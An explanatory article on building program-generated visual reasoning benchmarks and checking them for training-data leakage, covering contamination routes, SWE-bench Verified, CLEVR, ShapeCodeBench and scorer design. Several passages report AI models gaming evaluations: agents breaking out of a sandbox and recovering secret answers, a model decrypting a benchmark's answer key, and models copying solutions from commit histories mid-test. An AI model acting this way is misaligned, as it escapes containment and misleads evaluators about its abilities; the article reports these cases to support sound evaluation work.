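# Program-generated visual reasoning benchmarks and how to check them for training-data leakage

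## How test items leak into training, and why generate them instead

A benchmark is a set of test cases and a rule for marking the answers, which researchers use to compare AI models. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text, so its benchmarks consist of pictures with questions about them, such as "How many chairs are in this photograph?" or "Which bar in this chart is tallest?" Each test case is called an item and includes an image, a question and the correct answer. The score is usually the percentage of items the model gets right, and people read it as a measure of an ability such as counting or reading charts.

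A score on a visual reasoning benchmark is evidence of reasoning only if the model has not seen the items before. Developers train a vision-language model (VLM) on a pretraining corpus, a collection of text and images that is too large for anyone to read through and is largely copied automatically from the web. Benchmarks are on the web too, so their items can end up in the corpus, which researchers call leakage or contamination. A model that trained on an item may recall the answer instead of working it out, and the score alone does not show which it did. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both score 92 percent on an exam, one of whom had the answer key.

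One way to address leakage is to write a program that makes test items instead of collecting them. This program, called a generator, turns a number called the seed and a few settings into an item. Suppose the seed is 41 and the settings specify three shapes. The seed determines every random choice the generator makes, and the result is a list: a red circle at position (20, 30), a blue square at (70, 35), and a green triangle at (45, 80), with the first coordinate counted from the left edge. Drawing code called the renderer turns the list into an image. A template supplies the question, "What color is the leftmost shape?", and the generator computes the answer from the list. The circle has the smallest first coordinate, 20, so the answer is "red". The model gets the image and the question but never the list. The scorer, the code that decides whether an output is right, compares the model's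 reply with "red" and must also handle replies such as "Red." and "the red one".

The generator program makes the same item every time it runs with the same seed, and normally makes a different item when the seed changes. CLEVR, a 2017 benchmark of rendered blocks and balls, made this design familiar. The design is attractive because new items take almost no effort to make and no person has to label them.

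### Five routes into a model

Angulo and colleagues argue that contamination is at least five different faults, which they sort by how information about the answer reached the model. It can arrive during the test or during training. If it arrives during training, it can concern the item itself, the material the item was written from, a later event that settled the answer, or only the general population of similar items. They don't cover images, but their definitions apply to them easily enough.

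| Route | What reached the model | A visual example | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, in any wording or format | A crawler copies a chart question and its answer from the benchmark's download page | Keeping the items private; deleting them from the corpus |
| Derivative | The material behind the item | A private anatomy quiz uses diagrams from a textbook that is in the corpus, captions included | Tracing the sources; asking questions that no single source answers |
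| Temporal | The outcome that settled the answer | A question asks where the storm in a satellite image will reach land, and the model trained on later news | Asking only about matters still open when training ended |
| Distributional | The pattern of the items | The shape puzzles are new, but the model trained on a million puzzles from the same template | Changing or regenerating items without changing the skill, and reporting any difference in score |
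| Acquired | The answer, during the test | A model with file access opens the folder that holds the answer file | Isolating the run, removing answer files, reading the transcripts |

The usual remedy is a private test set, kept on a server where nobody can download the items. This stops crawlers from copying the items directly, but it doesn't prevent the other leaks in the table. The anatomy quiz still leaks because the textbook was public before anyone wrote the quiz, so the model only has to remember a caption. Tracing sources would catch that leak but not the one in the storm item, where the satellite image predates the landfall and what leaked was news of the landfall. Writing items about events after the end of training prevents that leak, but it doesn't help with the shape puzzles, where every item is new but the template is old. No control on training data can stop a model from opening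 the answer file during the test.

The distributional route is hard to judge because practice on similar problems is also how anyone learns. Simon Willison, a programmer who uses drawings of a pelican on a bicycle as an informal test of models, gets asked whether AI companies train on his published collection, which would be direct contamination. Training on drawings of thousands of other animals on other vehicles might be distributional contamination or might just teach the model to draw, and a search of the corpus for pelicans would not find it. Angulo and colleagues set no threshold, but ask the evaluator to fix beforehand a family of changes that should not matter (new names, new numbers, an irrelevant extra clause) and to report the score with and without them. A gap larger than chance is evidence of contamination, but not proof.

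In a recent case of acquired contamination, from July 2026, models with their safety classifiers deliberately switched off broke out of their sandbox while taking a hacking benchmark. According to the account Angulo and colleagues assembled, the agents had also worked out within hours how the benchmark generated each task's secret answer, and OpenAI, which ran the test, later acknowledged that the scheme can be recovered from the benchmark's published code. Nobody has established whether this affected a reported score. Publishing a generator for a visual benchmark carries a similar risk, because a model that can run code and has both the generator and the seed can compute the answer without looking at the picture.

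### The older protections and where they give way

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys several long-standing defenses for fixed test sets and the weaknesses of those defenses.

A canary string is a unique run of characters that authors paste into their benchmark files so that developers can search a corpus for it and remove every document that contains it. BIG-bench, a collection of language tasks from 2022, made the practice popular. A model that can recite the string has probably trained on something that contained it, but not necessarily on the test items, because blog posts about evaluation carry the string too. Filtering by canary also works only if developers choose to do it, and a developer who wants to cheat won't. The LessWrong post *Reasons to care about canary strings* lists GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro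 and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that have reproduced canaries, and it reports that Google filters for benchmark text instead. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this as the stronger method because it catches test questions even when nobody pasted the string beside them. That seems right for text. Canaries are even weaker for images, because an image file copied from a web page is separated from the string on that page.

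Encrypting the published files keeps crawlers from reading them, and evaluators unlock them with a key. Chen and colleagues point to the computing overhead and the burden of managing keys, and a single exposed key defeats the protection. Encryption may also fail without human carelessness. Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis* describes a model that guessed which benchmark it was taking and then found a way to decrypt the answer key.

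Some benchmark developers publish the questions but withhold the correct answers, as with the language benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE. A central server marks submissions, so outsiders can't check the marking or study the errors in detail. Withholding answers also gives little protection for simple visual items, because anyone who has the pictures can write the answers.

Developers use overlap filters to search the training corpus for stretches of words that also occur in the benchmark, and delete the matches. These filters miss paraphrased test items. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to GPT-4's level. For images, developers compare perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that stay nearly the same when a picture is resized or recompressed.

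Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case where such a filter was not enough. According to *Benchmark Contamination* and *Section 6*, two pages of public notes on the card, Anthropic filtered by perceptual hash but still found a large fraction of the images from MMMU-Pro, an exam-style VLM benchmark, in its training data. The images came from textbooks and homework sites. Anthropic left the MMMU-Pro score out of the card because it could not build equally hard variants to measure the leak's effect.

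Most of the question-answer pairs in CharXiv, a benchmark of charts from research papers, were in the corpus, yet the model scored 83.2 percent on original items and 85.1 percent on altered ones. With only 100 altered items, the difference is within noise, but a large memorization effect should have made the score on the original items higher. So finding test items in a corpus does not by itself show that the score is inflated.

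### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented retirement of a leaked benchmark is that of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task gives the model a bug report from an open-source Python project and the code as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests check whether the model's change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

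Part of the problem was faulty grading. Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found material faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentions, and others checked for features that the description left out. The 138 tasks were selected for difficulty, so the rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower. Even so, the 82 faulty tasks make up 16 percent of the full 500. Leading scores had already reached 80.9 percent, so skill alone could not raise them much further.

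The rest was leakage. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, varying its prompts. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

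Flawed grading and leakage made each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter it remembered from the project's release notes. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the task did not state it, so a model that didn't remember the notes could write a correct fix and still fail the tests.

Angulo and colleagues call contamination direct if holding out the benchmark would have prevented the exposure, and derivative if it would not. The exposure here is mostly derivative, because the bug reports, fixes and release notes come from public repositories that would exist without SWE-bench. The recall from task IDs could come from either kind, since the IDs are part of the benchmark but contain the projects' own change numbers. A private test set built from the same repositories would have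 been open to the same recall.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, in which its probes found fewer and milder leaks. It later withdrew the recommendation because about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories during the test, a clear example of the acquired route, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

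### What a leak is worth in points

The SWE-bench audit established that models had seen tasks, but it could not measure how much this helped them. Measuring that requires comparing the same model with and without the leak. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at small scale in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They trained language models from scratch in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with worked solutions. Each model trained on 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter regardless of the number of copies, so extra copies replaced web text instead of lengthening the training.

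Scores hardly changed with up to ten copies of the test in the training data. They rose sharply at around 100 copies, and at 316 the model got nearly every problem right when it always picked the most probable next token. Without contamination, models this small get very few competition mathematics problems right, so almost all of that score comes from memorization.

The leak showed up much sooner in the models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, in this case the reference solutions. According to the team's fitted curves, a single copy of the test set was enough to bring almost every model below the loss that training on clean text with unlimited computing power would reach. A leak can therefore be measurable well before it affects the percentage of right answers.

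Training for up to 16 times as long on new web text diluted the effect of contamination. Lightly contaminated models got better at predicting the test solutions, while heavily contaminated ones got worse. Further training on MATH's legitimate practice problems also raised the loss of models that had seen more than ten copies, presumably because they forgot some of what they had memorized. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of 40 at 1,000 copies. Long solutions were harder to recite than short ones, since one error can throw off everything after it. VLM benchmarks lack this protection because their answers are typically a single number, letter or color.

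The 100-copy threshold should not be applied to large models. MATH's test set is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up roughly 2 percent of the 344-million-parameter model's training data. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.001 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves warn that the thresholds may shift with scale. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) likewise reports that test questions appearing four times in the training data have less effect as the number of training steps increases.

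At a larger scale, *Gaperon* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose last 100 billion training tokens deliberately included benchmark test sets. Its average scores matched those of leading models without far exceeding them, so an inflated score can look plausible. Inflation can also vary with model size. Angulo and colleagues cite a machine-translation study in which contamination raised scores about 2.5 times as much at 8 billion parameters as at 1 billion, which is enough to change the order of models on a leaderboard. None of these experiments used images, so it is unclear how far the numbers carry over to VLMs.

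### What generation removes

A test item generated after a model is trained cannot have been in its training data, in any wording or format, so generation is a strong defense against direct leakage. This defense requires unused seeds and a generator with enough variety that a new seed doesn't reproduce an old item. A published set of generated items that everybody reuses is as exposed to leakage as any other file on the web.

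Derivative and temporal contamination are mostly not a concern for plain shapes, which have no textbook source and no later outcome. Both become possible again when a generator uses existing photographs, maps or diagrams. The sources disagree about distributional contamination. Angulo and colleagues count regeneration from a published generator as a remedy, while Chen and colleagues warn that public rule-generated data may raise the risk. Acquired contamination remains possible, and is more likely if the model can access the generator and its seeds during the run. Generating fresh items removes direct contamination by construction, but a claim that a generated benchmark is free of the other four kinds needs separate evidence for each.

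## Writing the generator, the renderer and the scorer

Generated items protect against direct leakage only if the program that makes them works properly. The developer has to choose a skill to test, describe scenes symbolically, sample and draw them, compute the correct answers and score the model's responses. These choices affect one another. For example, if a benchmark is meant to test whether a model can see shapes, a scorer that accepts only pixel-perfect coordinates would instead test whether the model can measure them.

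### The skill and the form of the task

A failure is easier to interpret when an item tests one narrow skill. "How many giraffes are sitting down?" requires a model to recognize giraffes, judge their posture and count, so a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. *BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025) therefore tests counting, locating and identifying separately, on computer-made scenes of chess pieces and playing cards.

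The skill should also be one that current models still haven't mastered, such as counting. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) compares six leading general-purpose models on 34 visual capabilities. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored 82.7 on visual counting, while people scored 94.0.

Most generated benchmarks take one of two forms. One is question answering, as in the first section's example of the leftmost shape. Short answers are easy to score, and a question can target a single relation, such as which of two objects is further left. But a model that guesses at random among eight colors is right 12.5 percent of the time, and a correct answer confirms only one fact about the picture.

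In the other form, often called inverse graphics, the model has to write the program that drew the image. The model has almost no chance of guessing the program, and a single output tests how well it reads every shape. But it also has to produce precise coordinates and valid code, so a low score can have causes other than poor vision.

### Describing the scene

The symbolic description should contain everything the questions and the scorer will need, because recovering it from the pixels later would be a vision problem in itself. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) describes each scene as a list of three to ten objects. Every object has a shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), one of two sizes, one of two materials, one of eight colors and a position on the ground. That makes 96 kinds of object, ignoring position. For each object, the description also records which others are to its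 left, to its right, behind it and in front of it.

Spatial words need definitions that a program can apply, because the ordinary meaning of a word like "behind" depends on the viewpoint and the context. Johnson and colleagues project the camera's viewing direction onto the ground and call one object behind another if it lies further along that direction. A program can always apply this rule, but a person might disagree with the result when two objects are nearly level. The generator therefore keeps small horizontal and vertical margins between the objects' centers in the picture, which makes such cases rarer.

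Plain blocks also keep a model from using general knowledge to guess an answer, such as the color of a cylinder. With chess pieces, general knowledge can affect the answer. When Arnould and colleagues put a single piece on a four-by-four board, LLaMA-4-Scout repeatedly gave rows and columns that did not exist, probably because it defaulted to the usual eight-by-eight board. In their prompt for the counting task, they tell the model that this is not a real chess game and that the pieces can be anywhere.

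### Sampling scenes

The simplest way to make scenes that obey rules is rejection sampling. The generator generates a random object, checks it against the rules, and if it breaks one, discards it and tries again. The author only has to write the checks ("no two objects intersect", "every object is at least partly visible"), not a procedure for constructing a legal scene directly.

Rejection sampling can run forever if the rules are too strict, as when ten large shapes cannot fit on a canvas without touching, so the code needs a limit on attempts. It also produces scenes with more small shapes than the settings suggest, because large shapes collide more often and the generator rejects them more often. An author who reports a size range should count the sizes in the generated scenes.

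Arnould and colleagues' generator makes every combination of the variables under test, using values the user lists in a configuration file. One to four objects at five levels of blur gives 20 combinations, so five or ten images of each makes a set of 100 or 200. The camera and the other settings stay the same, so the builder can attribute a falling score to the blur or the count. The drawback is that each new variable multiplies the number of combinations. Testing four camera distances as well would turn 20 combinations into 80. Random sampling covers many more variables with the same number of images, but leaves few examples of any particular combination.

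### Rendering

The renderer should draw the same picture from the same description every time. This matters most when the scorer compares images pixel by pixel, because a new version of a drawing library can move the edge of a circle by a pixel. ShapeCodeBench, described below, uses Pillow, a common Python image library, and includes a digital fingerprint of every image so that others can confirm they have regenerated the same test.

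CLEVR and BYO-Eval both use Blender, a free 3D graphics program. CLEVR's generator randomly shifts the lights and camera slightly for each image, so a model can't rely on one fixed view. BYO-Eval keeps them fixed unless the experiment is testing their effect. Random shifts suit a benchmark that measures a broad ability, while keeping the lights and camera fixed is better for finding out what causes a failure.

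### Computing answers with functional programs

CLEVR's main contribution to later generators was to store each question as a functional program, a chain of small operations run on the scene description. The program for "How many red things are there?" takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. Longer questions need branches. For "How many things are red or square?", one branch collects the red things and another collects the squares. The program then merges the two sets before counting, so that a red square counts once. In the three-shape scene from the first section, the branches return the red circle and the blue square, so the answer is 2.

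Johnson and colleagues wrote 90 question families. Each family pairs one program template with about four English wordings, some of them written by crowdworkers, and the generator fills the blanks in both with the same values. The templates have up to 19 blanks, so 90 families were enough to generate nearly a million questions about 100,000 images. More than 853,000 of the questions are unique.

Filling the blanks at random produces many bad questions. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" is ill-posed if several cubes are to the right of the sphere, because it has no single answer. If the scene contains only one cube, the question is degenerate, because a model can ignore the sphere and the word "right" and report the cube's color without any spatial reasoning.

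There are too many combinations to try, so the generator fills in one blank at a time and drops a branch as soon as it doesn't fit the scene. If the scene has no sphere, the generator skips every question about things to the right of a sphere.

The answers need balancing too, because if most counting questions had the answer 1, a model could do well without using the picture. CLEVR's generator uses rejection sampling again here, discarding questions until the answers within each family are roughly evenly spread. Johnson and colleagues checked the result with a network that received only the questions. On questions about an object's attributes, it scored close to 50 percent for size and for material, 33.3 percent for shape and 12.5 percent for color, which is what guessing would give.

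Each question's functional program lists the steps needed to answer it, so a researcher can also score counting questions separately from comparisons, or short chains of steps from branching ones, without labeling anything by hand.

*DDRprog* (2018) reports that new network designs quickly solved CLEVR, both with and without access to the programs. Those networks had 70,000 training images from the same generator as the test images. Johnson and colleagues had warned from the start that a system built around CLEVR's small world might do well there and fail elsewhere, and recommended using CLEVR alongside other datasets.

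### ShapeCodeBench: writing the program behind the picture

*ShapeCodeBench* (Kumar, 2026) gives a model a black-and-white image and asks for the program that drew it. The canvas is 512 by 512 pixels, and the drawing language has four commands: filled circle, hollow circle, filled square and hollow square. Each takes a center and a radius or size in whole pixels, and the hollow shapes also take a stroke width. A program is a list of commands, one per line.

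Because every shape is black, the order of the commands doesn't affect the picture. Programs with different shapes can also draw the same image, for instance if one adds a small filled circle entirely inside a larger one. Comparing the text of the model's program with the original would therefore mark some perfect drawings wrong. Render-based scoring avoids this by running the model's program through the renderer and comparing the two images.

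Running code written by a model is risky, so ShapeCodeBench uses a restricted parser. It accepts only calls to the four commands with named whole-number arguments, and rejects everything else, including imports, variables and loops. It also checks ranges, so a center must lie between 0 and 511 and a hollow circle's stroke cannot be wider than its radius. These restrictions also improve the test, because a program cannot load the target image and paste it onto the canvas.

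The generator builds each scene by rejection sampling from a single seed. It has three difficulty tiers:

| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shapes | 1–3 | 3–6 | 6–10 |
| Radius or size, in pixels | 64–160 | 32–128 | 16–128 |
| Stroke width, in pixels | 2–6 | 2–8 | 1–10 |
| Clipping probability (shapes cut off by the canvas edge) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Largest allowed overlap between two shapes' bounding boxes | 0.02 | 0.35 | No limit |
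| At least one overlap required | No | No | Yes |

A bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle around a shape. The table's overlap figures are intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The tiers change six settings at once, so a drop in score from easy to hard doesn't show whether crowding, clipping or smaller shapes caused it. BYO-Eval's images, which vary one factor at a time, could separate these causes.

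The frozen set has 150 items, 50 from each tier. Its seeds are public, and regenerating the whole set takes less than a second.

### A prediction three pixels off

Kumar reports three measures of how well the two images match. Exact match is 1 if every pixel agrees and 0 otherwise. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that agree. Foreground overlap is the intersection over union of the black pixels, which is the number that are black in both images divided by the number that are black in at least one. A program that fails to parse or run gets 0 on all three.

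Consider an easy scene with two shapes:

```
filled_square(cx=150, cy=150, size=100)
square(cx=350, cy=350, size=100, stroke=4)
```

Suppose the model finds both shapes and gets their sizes right, but places them three pixels too far to the right:

```
filled_square(cx=153, cy=150, size=100)
square(cx=353, cy=350, size=100, stroke=4)
```

If each square is exactly 100 pixels wide, the filled square has 10,000 black pixels. After the shift, 9,700 pixels are black in both images and 10,300 in at least one, an overlap of 0.94. The hollow square, with lines four pixels thick, has only 1,536 black pixels. After the same shift, 960 are black in both images and 2,112 in at least one, an overlap of 0.45. For the whole picture, the foreground overlap is 10,660 divided by 12,412, or 0.86, and the exact-match score is 0.

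The pixel accuracy of 0.993 means little because most of the canvas is white in both pictures. A program that drew only one tiny dot in a corner would score about 0.956 on this scene.

Exact match also gives low scores to models that get most numbers right, because one wrong number fails the whole scene. This scene has seven numbers. A model that got each one right 90 percent of the time, independently, would match the picture exactly 48 percent of the time. A hard scene with four filled and four hollow shapes has 28 numbers, and the same model would match it about 5 percent of the time.

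### Results on 150 items

Kumar tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at two levels of reasoning effort each, with a short instruction and no worked examples. For comparison, he wrote a classical computer vision heuristic that finds each connected black area, uses its proportions to decide whether it is a circle or a square and whether it is hollow, and then measures it. The table gives average scores, with 95 percent intervals from repeatedly resampling the 150 items.

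| System | Exact match | Foreground overlap | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical heuristic | 0.087 (0.047–0.133) | 0.583 (0.535–0.628) | 0.881 (0.862–0.898) |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 0.027 (0.007–0.053) | 0.850 (0.813–0.884) | 0.963 (0.937–0.984) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high effort | 0.020 (0.000–0.040) | 0.865 (0.836–0.893) | 0.983 (0.969–0.991) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high effort | 0.000 (0.000–0.000) | 0.439 (0.403–0.474) | 0.900 (0.873–0.919) |
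| Claude Opus 4.7, max effort | 0.000 (0.000–0.000) | 0.461 (0.427–0.495) | 0.919 (0.912–0.927) |

The exact-match differences come from very few images. The heuristic matched 13, GPT-5.5 matched four at medium effort and three at extra high effort, and Claude matched none. Claude's interval has zero width because resampling 150 failures can only produce failures, but its true match rate could plausibly be as high as about 2 percent.

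Each of the three measures ranks the systems in a different order. The heuristic scores highest on exact match, and GPT-5.5 scores highest on foreground overlap. Claude scores higher than the heuristic on pixel accuracy but lower on foreground overlap.

The heuristic does well on exact match because it measures pixels directly. When shapes are separate, its measurements are sometimes perfect, and all 13 of its matches came from the easy tier. When shapes overlap, it treats the merged black area as a single object, and its drawing can be badly wrong. Kumar found that GPT-5.5 usually recovered the right shapes in roughly the right places, even in crowded scenes, but missed by a few pixels. As the two-square example shows, such a drawing can score 0 on exact match and still get an overlap close to GPT-5.5's average. Exact match therefore mostly measures precision here. Foreground overlap depends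 more on finding all the shapes, so it is the better measure of whether a model understands a crowded picture.

The setup of the Claude runs was flawed. Kumar ran Claude through a coding tool with permission to read the folder containing the image, and the generator saves each image with a metadata file that includes the correct program. If that file was in the same folder, the runs were open to acquired contamination. Claude evidently didn't copy the answer, though, since there were no exact matches.

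### Newer models

The models Kumar tested date from spring 2026, and nobody appears to have published ShapeCodeBench scores for newer ones. Related tests suggest that newer models would do considerably better.

In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked models to list every shape in 50 dense synthetic scenes, one of which contains 173 shapes. They counted a list as perfect if every listed shape matched a different real shape of the same type within 20 pixels. GPT-6.1 produced a perfect list for 20 scenes and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 39. These scenes can be far more crowded than those in ShapeCodeBench's hard tier, but the tolerance is far looser than an exact match.

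*PixelBench* (2026) tests whether models can turn images into grids of colored pixels with at most 64 cells per side. GPT-6 Astra's combined score was 80.45, ahead of the pixelization algorithm PIA at 77.50. In Kumar's earlier tests, a conventional program beat the VLMs at exact drawing, but those tests used a 512-pixel canvas, which requires more precision.

Writing valid code is no longer much of an obstacle for models. *Ortho2CAD* (2026) has models turn engineering drawings into programs that build 3D parts, and GPT-5.5 produced valid code for every drawing in four test sets when it had extra computation for each answer. The extra computation also made the parts more accurate than those from a single attempt. Single-attempt results like Kumar's may therefore understate what the same models can do.

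The hardest current versions of the task involve motion. *4DCodeBench* (Shen, Kovačič and colleagues, 2026) gives models a video and asks for code that rebuilds the scene in 3D, including its motion. Across 18 models and 200 scenes, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, but it averaged only 0.67 on motion, compared with 0.91 on appearance and static shape.

ShapeCodeBench's figure of 0.027 therefore reflects what models could do in spring 2026, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the current limit.

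### How strict the scorer should be

The skill being tested determines which differences a scorer should count as errors and which it should ignore. For *TurtleBench*, Rismanchian, Razeghi and colleagues (2025) built 260 image-to-code tasks by hand in turtle graphics, a teaching language in which a cursor draws lines as it moves. Their scorer finds the box around each drawing, lines up the answer's drawing with the target, and accepts the answer if the black pixels overlap by more than 95 percent. They checked 2,000 pairs by eye and found three wrong verdicts.

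Under this rule, the two-square prediction above would count as correct, because both squares moved by the same amount and alignment removes the shift. If only the hollow square had moved, alignment could not correct the spacing between the shapes, and the drawing would fail. The rule is sensible for turtle graphics, where a pattern's position on the page usually doesn't matter, but it would be wrong for a test of whether a model can locate things.

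In *TurtleAI*, Wen, Staub and Singla (2026) go further and remove differences in position, scale and line width before comparing. They chose their threshold to agree with human judgments, which it did in 99.1 percent of cases. They acknowledge that the scorer can therefore no longer distinguish a large square from a small one, which some tasks require.

The answer format can matter as much as the tolerance. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on locating a colored square in a three-by-three grid. Models got 70.8 percent right when they answered with the name of a cell and 42.5 percent with pixel coordinates. On a four-by-four grid, the figures were 26.0 and 7.5 percent, with 6.25 percent expected from guessing. The pictures were equally hard to see with either answer format. ShapeCodeBench requires pixel coordinates, so its scores may partly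 reflect how well a model converts what it sees into numbers.

The choice of drawing language has a similar effect. Rismanchian and colleagues renamed the turtle commands and explained the new names in the prompt. GPT-4o's score for reproducing a shape fell from 19 to 6 percent, although the pictures and the available operations were the same. They suspect that the model had memorized turtle code, but unfamiliar instructions are also harder to follow, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. GPT-5.5 and Claude wrote valid ShapeCodeBench programs at least 97 percent of the time, so newer models seem to handle a small unfamiliar language well.

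A response can also contain more than one answer. In the scene with 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed all 173 correctly but then stated counts that added up to 188. Shi and colleagues found that the stated counts were wrong in 19 of the 20 scenes where GPT-6.1's list was perfect, and in all 39 where Sonnet 5.5's was. These responses would be marked wrong if the scorer used the stated counts, but right if it counted the list. Counting the list cut the error by 71 to 84 percent on the same responses. Sonnet also called rotated squares "diamonds", so its lists count as perfect only because the scorer treats the two terms as equivalent. A builder should decide on such equivalents and publish them before running any models, because adding them afterward makes it easier to favor a particular model.

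For complicated outputs, some builders use another VLM as the judge. Shen and colleagues showed people and a VLM the same pairs of reconstructions and asked which was closer to the original video. The VLM agreed with people 89.3 percent of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (92.1 percent). But when the two models being compared were close in overall quality, agreement was near chance. A VLM judge can therefore separate strong models from weak ones but shouldn't be used to rank models of similar quality. Automatic measures can also mislead. In the same benchmark, simple shapes that looked nothing like the scene scored well on checks for clean 3D surfaces, and Shen and colleagues left those checks out of the overall score.

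### Flat shapes, Blender scenes and rule puzzles

ShapeCodeBench tests perception of a single image. Rule-based puzzles also test whether a model can work out what several images have in common. *EasyARC* (Unsal and Akkus, 2025) adapts the format of ARC, a set of abstract puzzles made of colored grids. The model sees several grids before and after a transformation and must apply the same rule to a new grid. The scorer accepts only an exact copy of the correct output grid. Unlike in ShapeCodeBench, exact match doesn't penalize tiny measurement errors, because a grid has at most a few hundred cells and each cell has one of ten named colors.

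EasyARC has five kinds of puzzle, such as counting cells or copying a pattern with a flip, each at three difficulty levels. The generator picks easy, medium and hard puzzles with probabilities of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. In easy counting puzzles, the solver counts the odd-colored cells. In medium ones, the solver finds the size of the largest connected group, and hard ones add a striped background.

Unlike a shape generator, a puzzle generator can produce examples that fit several rules. Suppose the rule is "fill the output with the color of the lower half". If the lower half is also the larger part of the grid in every example, then "use the most common color" fits equally well, and a model that applies it hasn't made a mistake. Unsal and Akkus vary the examples to rule out such alternatives and include more examples in some puzzles than in others. Checking for every alternative rule is much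 harder than computing an answer from a known scene, because the puzzle's author has to think of the alternatives first.

Of the models that Unsal and Akkus tested in early 2025, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 20 percent. Their prompt supplies the new grid as text, so the pictures test only how well a model reads the examples. The results are too old to be evidence about current models.

| | Flat shapes (ShapeCodeBench) | Blender scenes (BYO-Eval) | Rule puzzles (EasyARC) |
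|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Every pixel follows from a short program; tiers change several settings together | One visual condition can vary while the rest stay fixed | Exact grids, but the author must exclude rival rules |
| Cost | 150 items in under a second | 3D models and slower rendering | Cheap images; each new kind of rule needs its own code |
| Variety | Four black shapes | Lighting, blur, distance, angle and overlap, on two games | Five kinds of puzzle, many grids of each |

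Blender's main advantage is that it can reproduce conditions that spoil real photographs. Arnould and colleagues vary the camera's distance from 1.7 to 7.5 meters, blur the image or overlap playing cards. They also score how far off an answer is, not only whether it is right, so naming a neighboring square on the chessboard counts as a smaller error than naming one at the far end. In one experiment with up to 21 chess pieces, a single accuracy figure would have hidden how GPT-4.1's errors grew with the number of pieces: it counted perfectly up to five, was off by about one on average up to 15, and then got worse.

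Running the models isn't necessarily expensive. That experiment used 210 images, cost 44 cents and took about 12 minutes. It takes the author longer to build objects, materials and camera setups that behave properly across the whole range of settings.

More images don't necessarily mean more variety. EasyARC's generator could produce millions of grids, but they would all be examples of the same five kinds of puzzle. To add variety to TurtleAI, Wen and colleagues started with 102 drawing exercises written by teaching experts and had a language model rewrite the programs, for example by adding a loop. They selected 619 of the resulting drawings by hand. This method can produce patterns that no sampling rule would have included, but it requires human labor, and a new seed is no longer enough to make a fresh test set.

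## Checking answers, shortcuts and legibility before release

A new item is useless if its answer is wrong, if a model can get it right without the picture, or if nobody can make out what the picture shows. The answer check should come first, because the other tests mean little if the answer key is wrong. Checks for shortcuts and legibility come next, and a test on people comes last because it costs the most.

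### Right answers, and all of them

A faulty generator makes the same mistake every time the same conditions arise, unlike people who label photographs by hand, whose mistakes are scattered. Suppose the three-shape generator from the first section finds the leftmost shape by sorting its list, and two shapes both have a first coordinate of 20. The code returns whichever shape the sort puts first, so the answer to every tied scene is arbitrary, and a model with perfect perception will lose points on about half of them. Generating more items adds more of these errors, but one fix to the code corrects the whole set.

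A second program that works out each answer independently will catch many such bugs. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) pairs every task with a solver or verifier that recomputes the answer from the scene's description. It also checks that each record is complete, the image is valid and the answer is an allowed one. But a verifier that reads the description can't catch errors in the drawing. If a scene has three shapes and the renderer hides a small circle behind a large square, the picture shows only two, but both programs will answer "three". Each puzzle in *Visual Cipher Bench* (2026) comes with a reference solver that uses only the images, which would expose this fault. For plain shapes, ordinary image processing similar to the heuristic Kumar wrote as a baseline for ShapeCodeBench can do the same job.

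The solver should also look for a second answer. A common method for logic puzzles is backtracking search, in which the program fills in one cell at a time, goes back a step whenever an entry breaks a rule, and keeps searching after it finds a solution. If it finds another, the generator discards the puzzle. Some generators build puzzles that can have only one answer. *Uni-MMMU* (2025) generates mazes without loops, so only one route joins any two cells, and then runs a search to confirm this.

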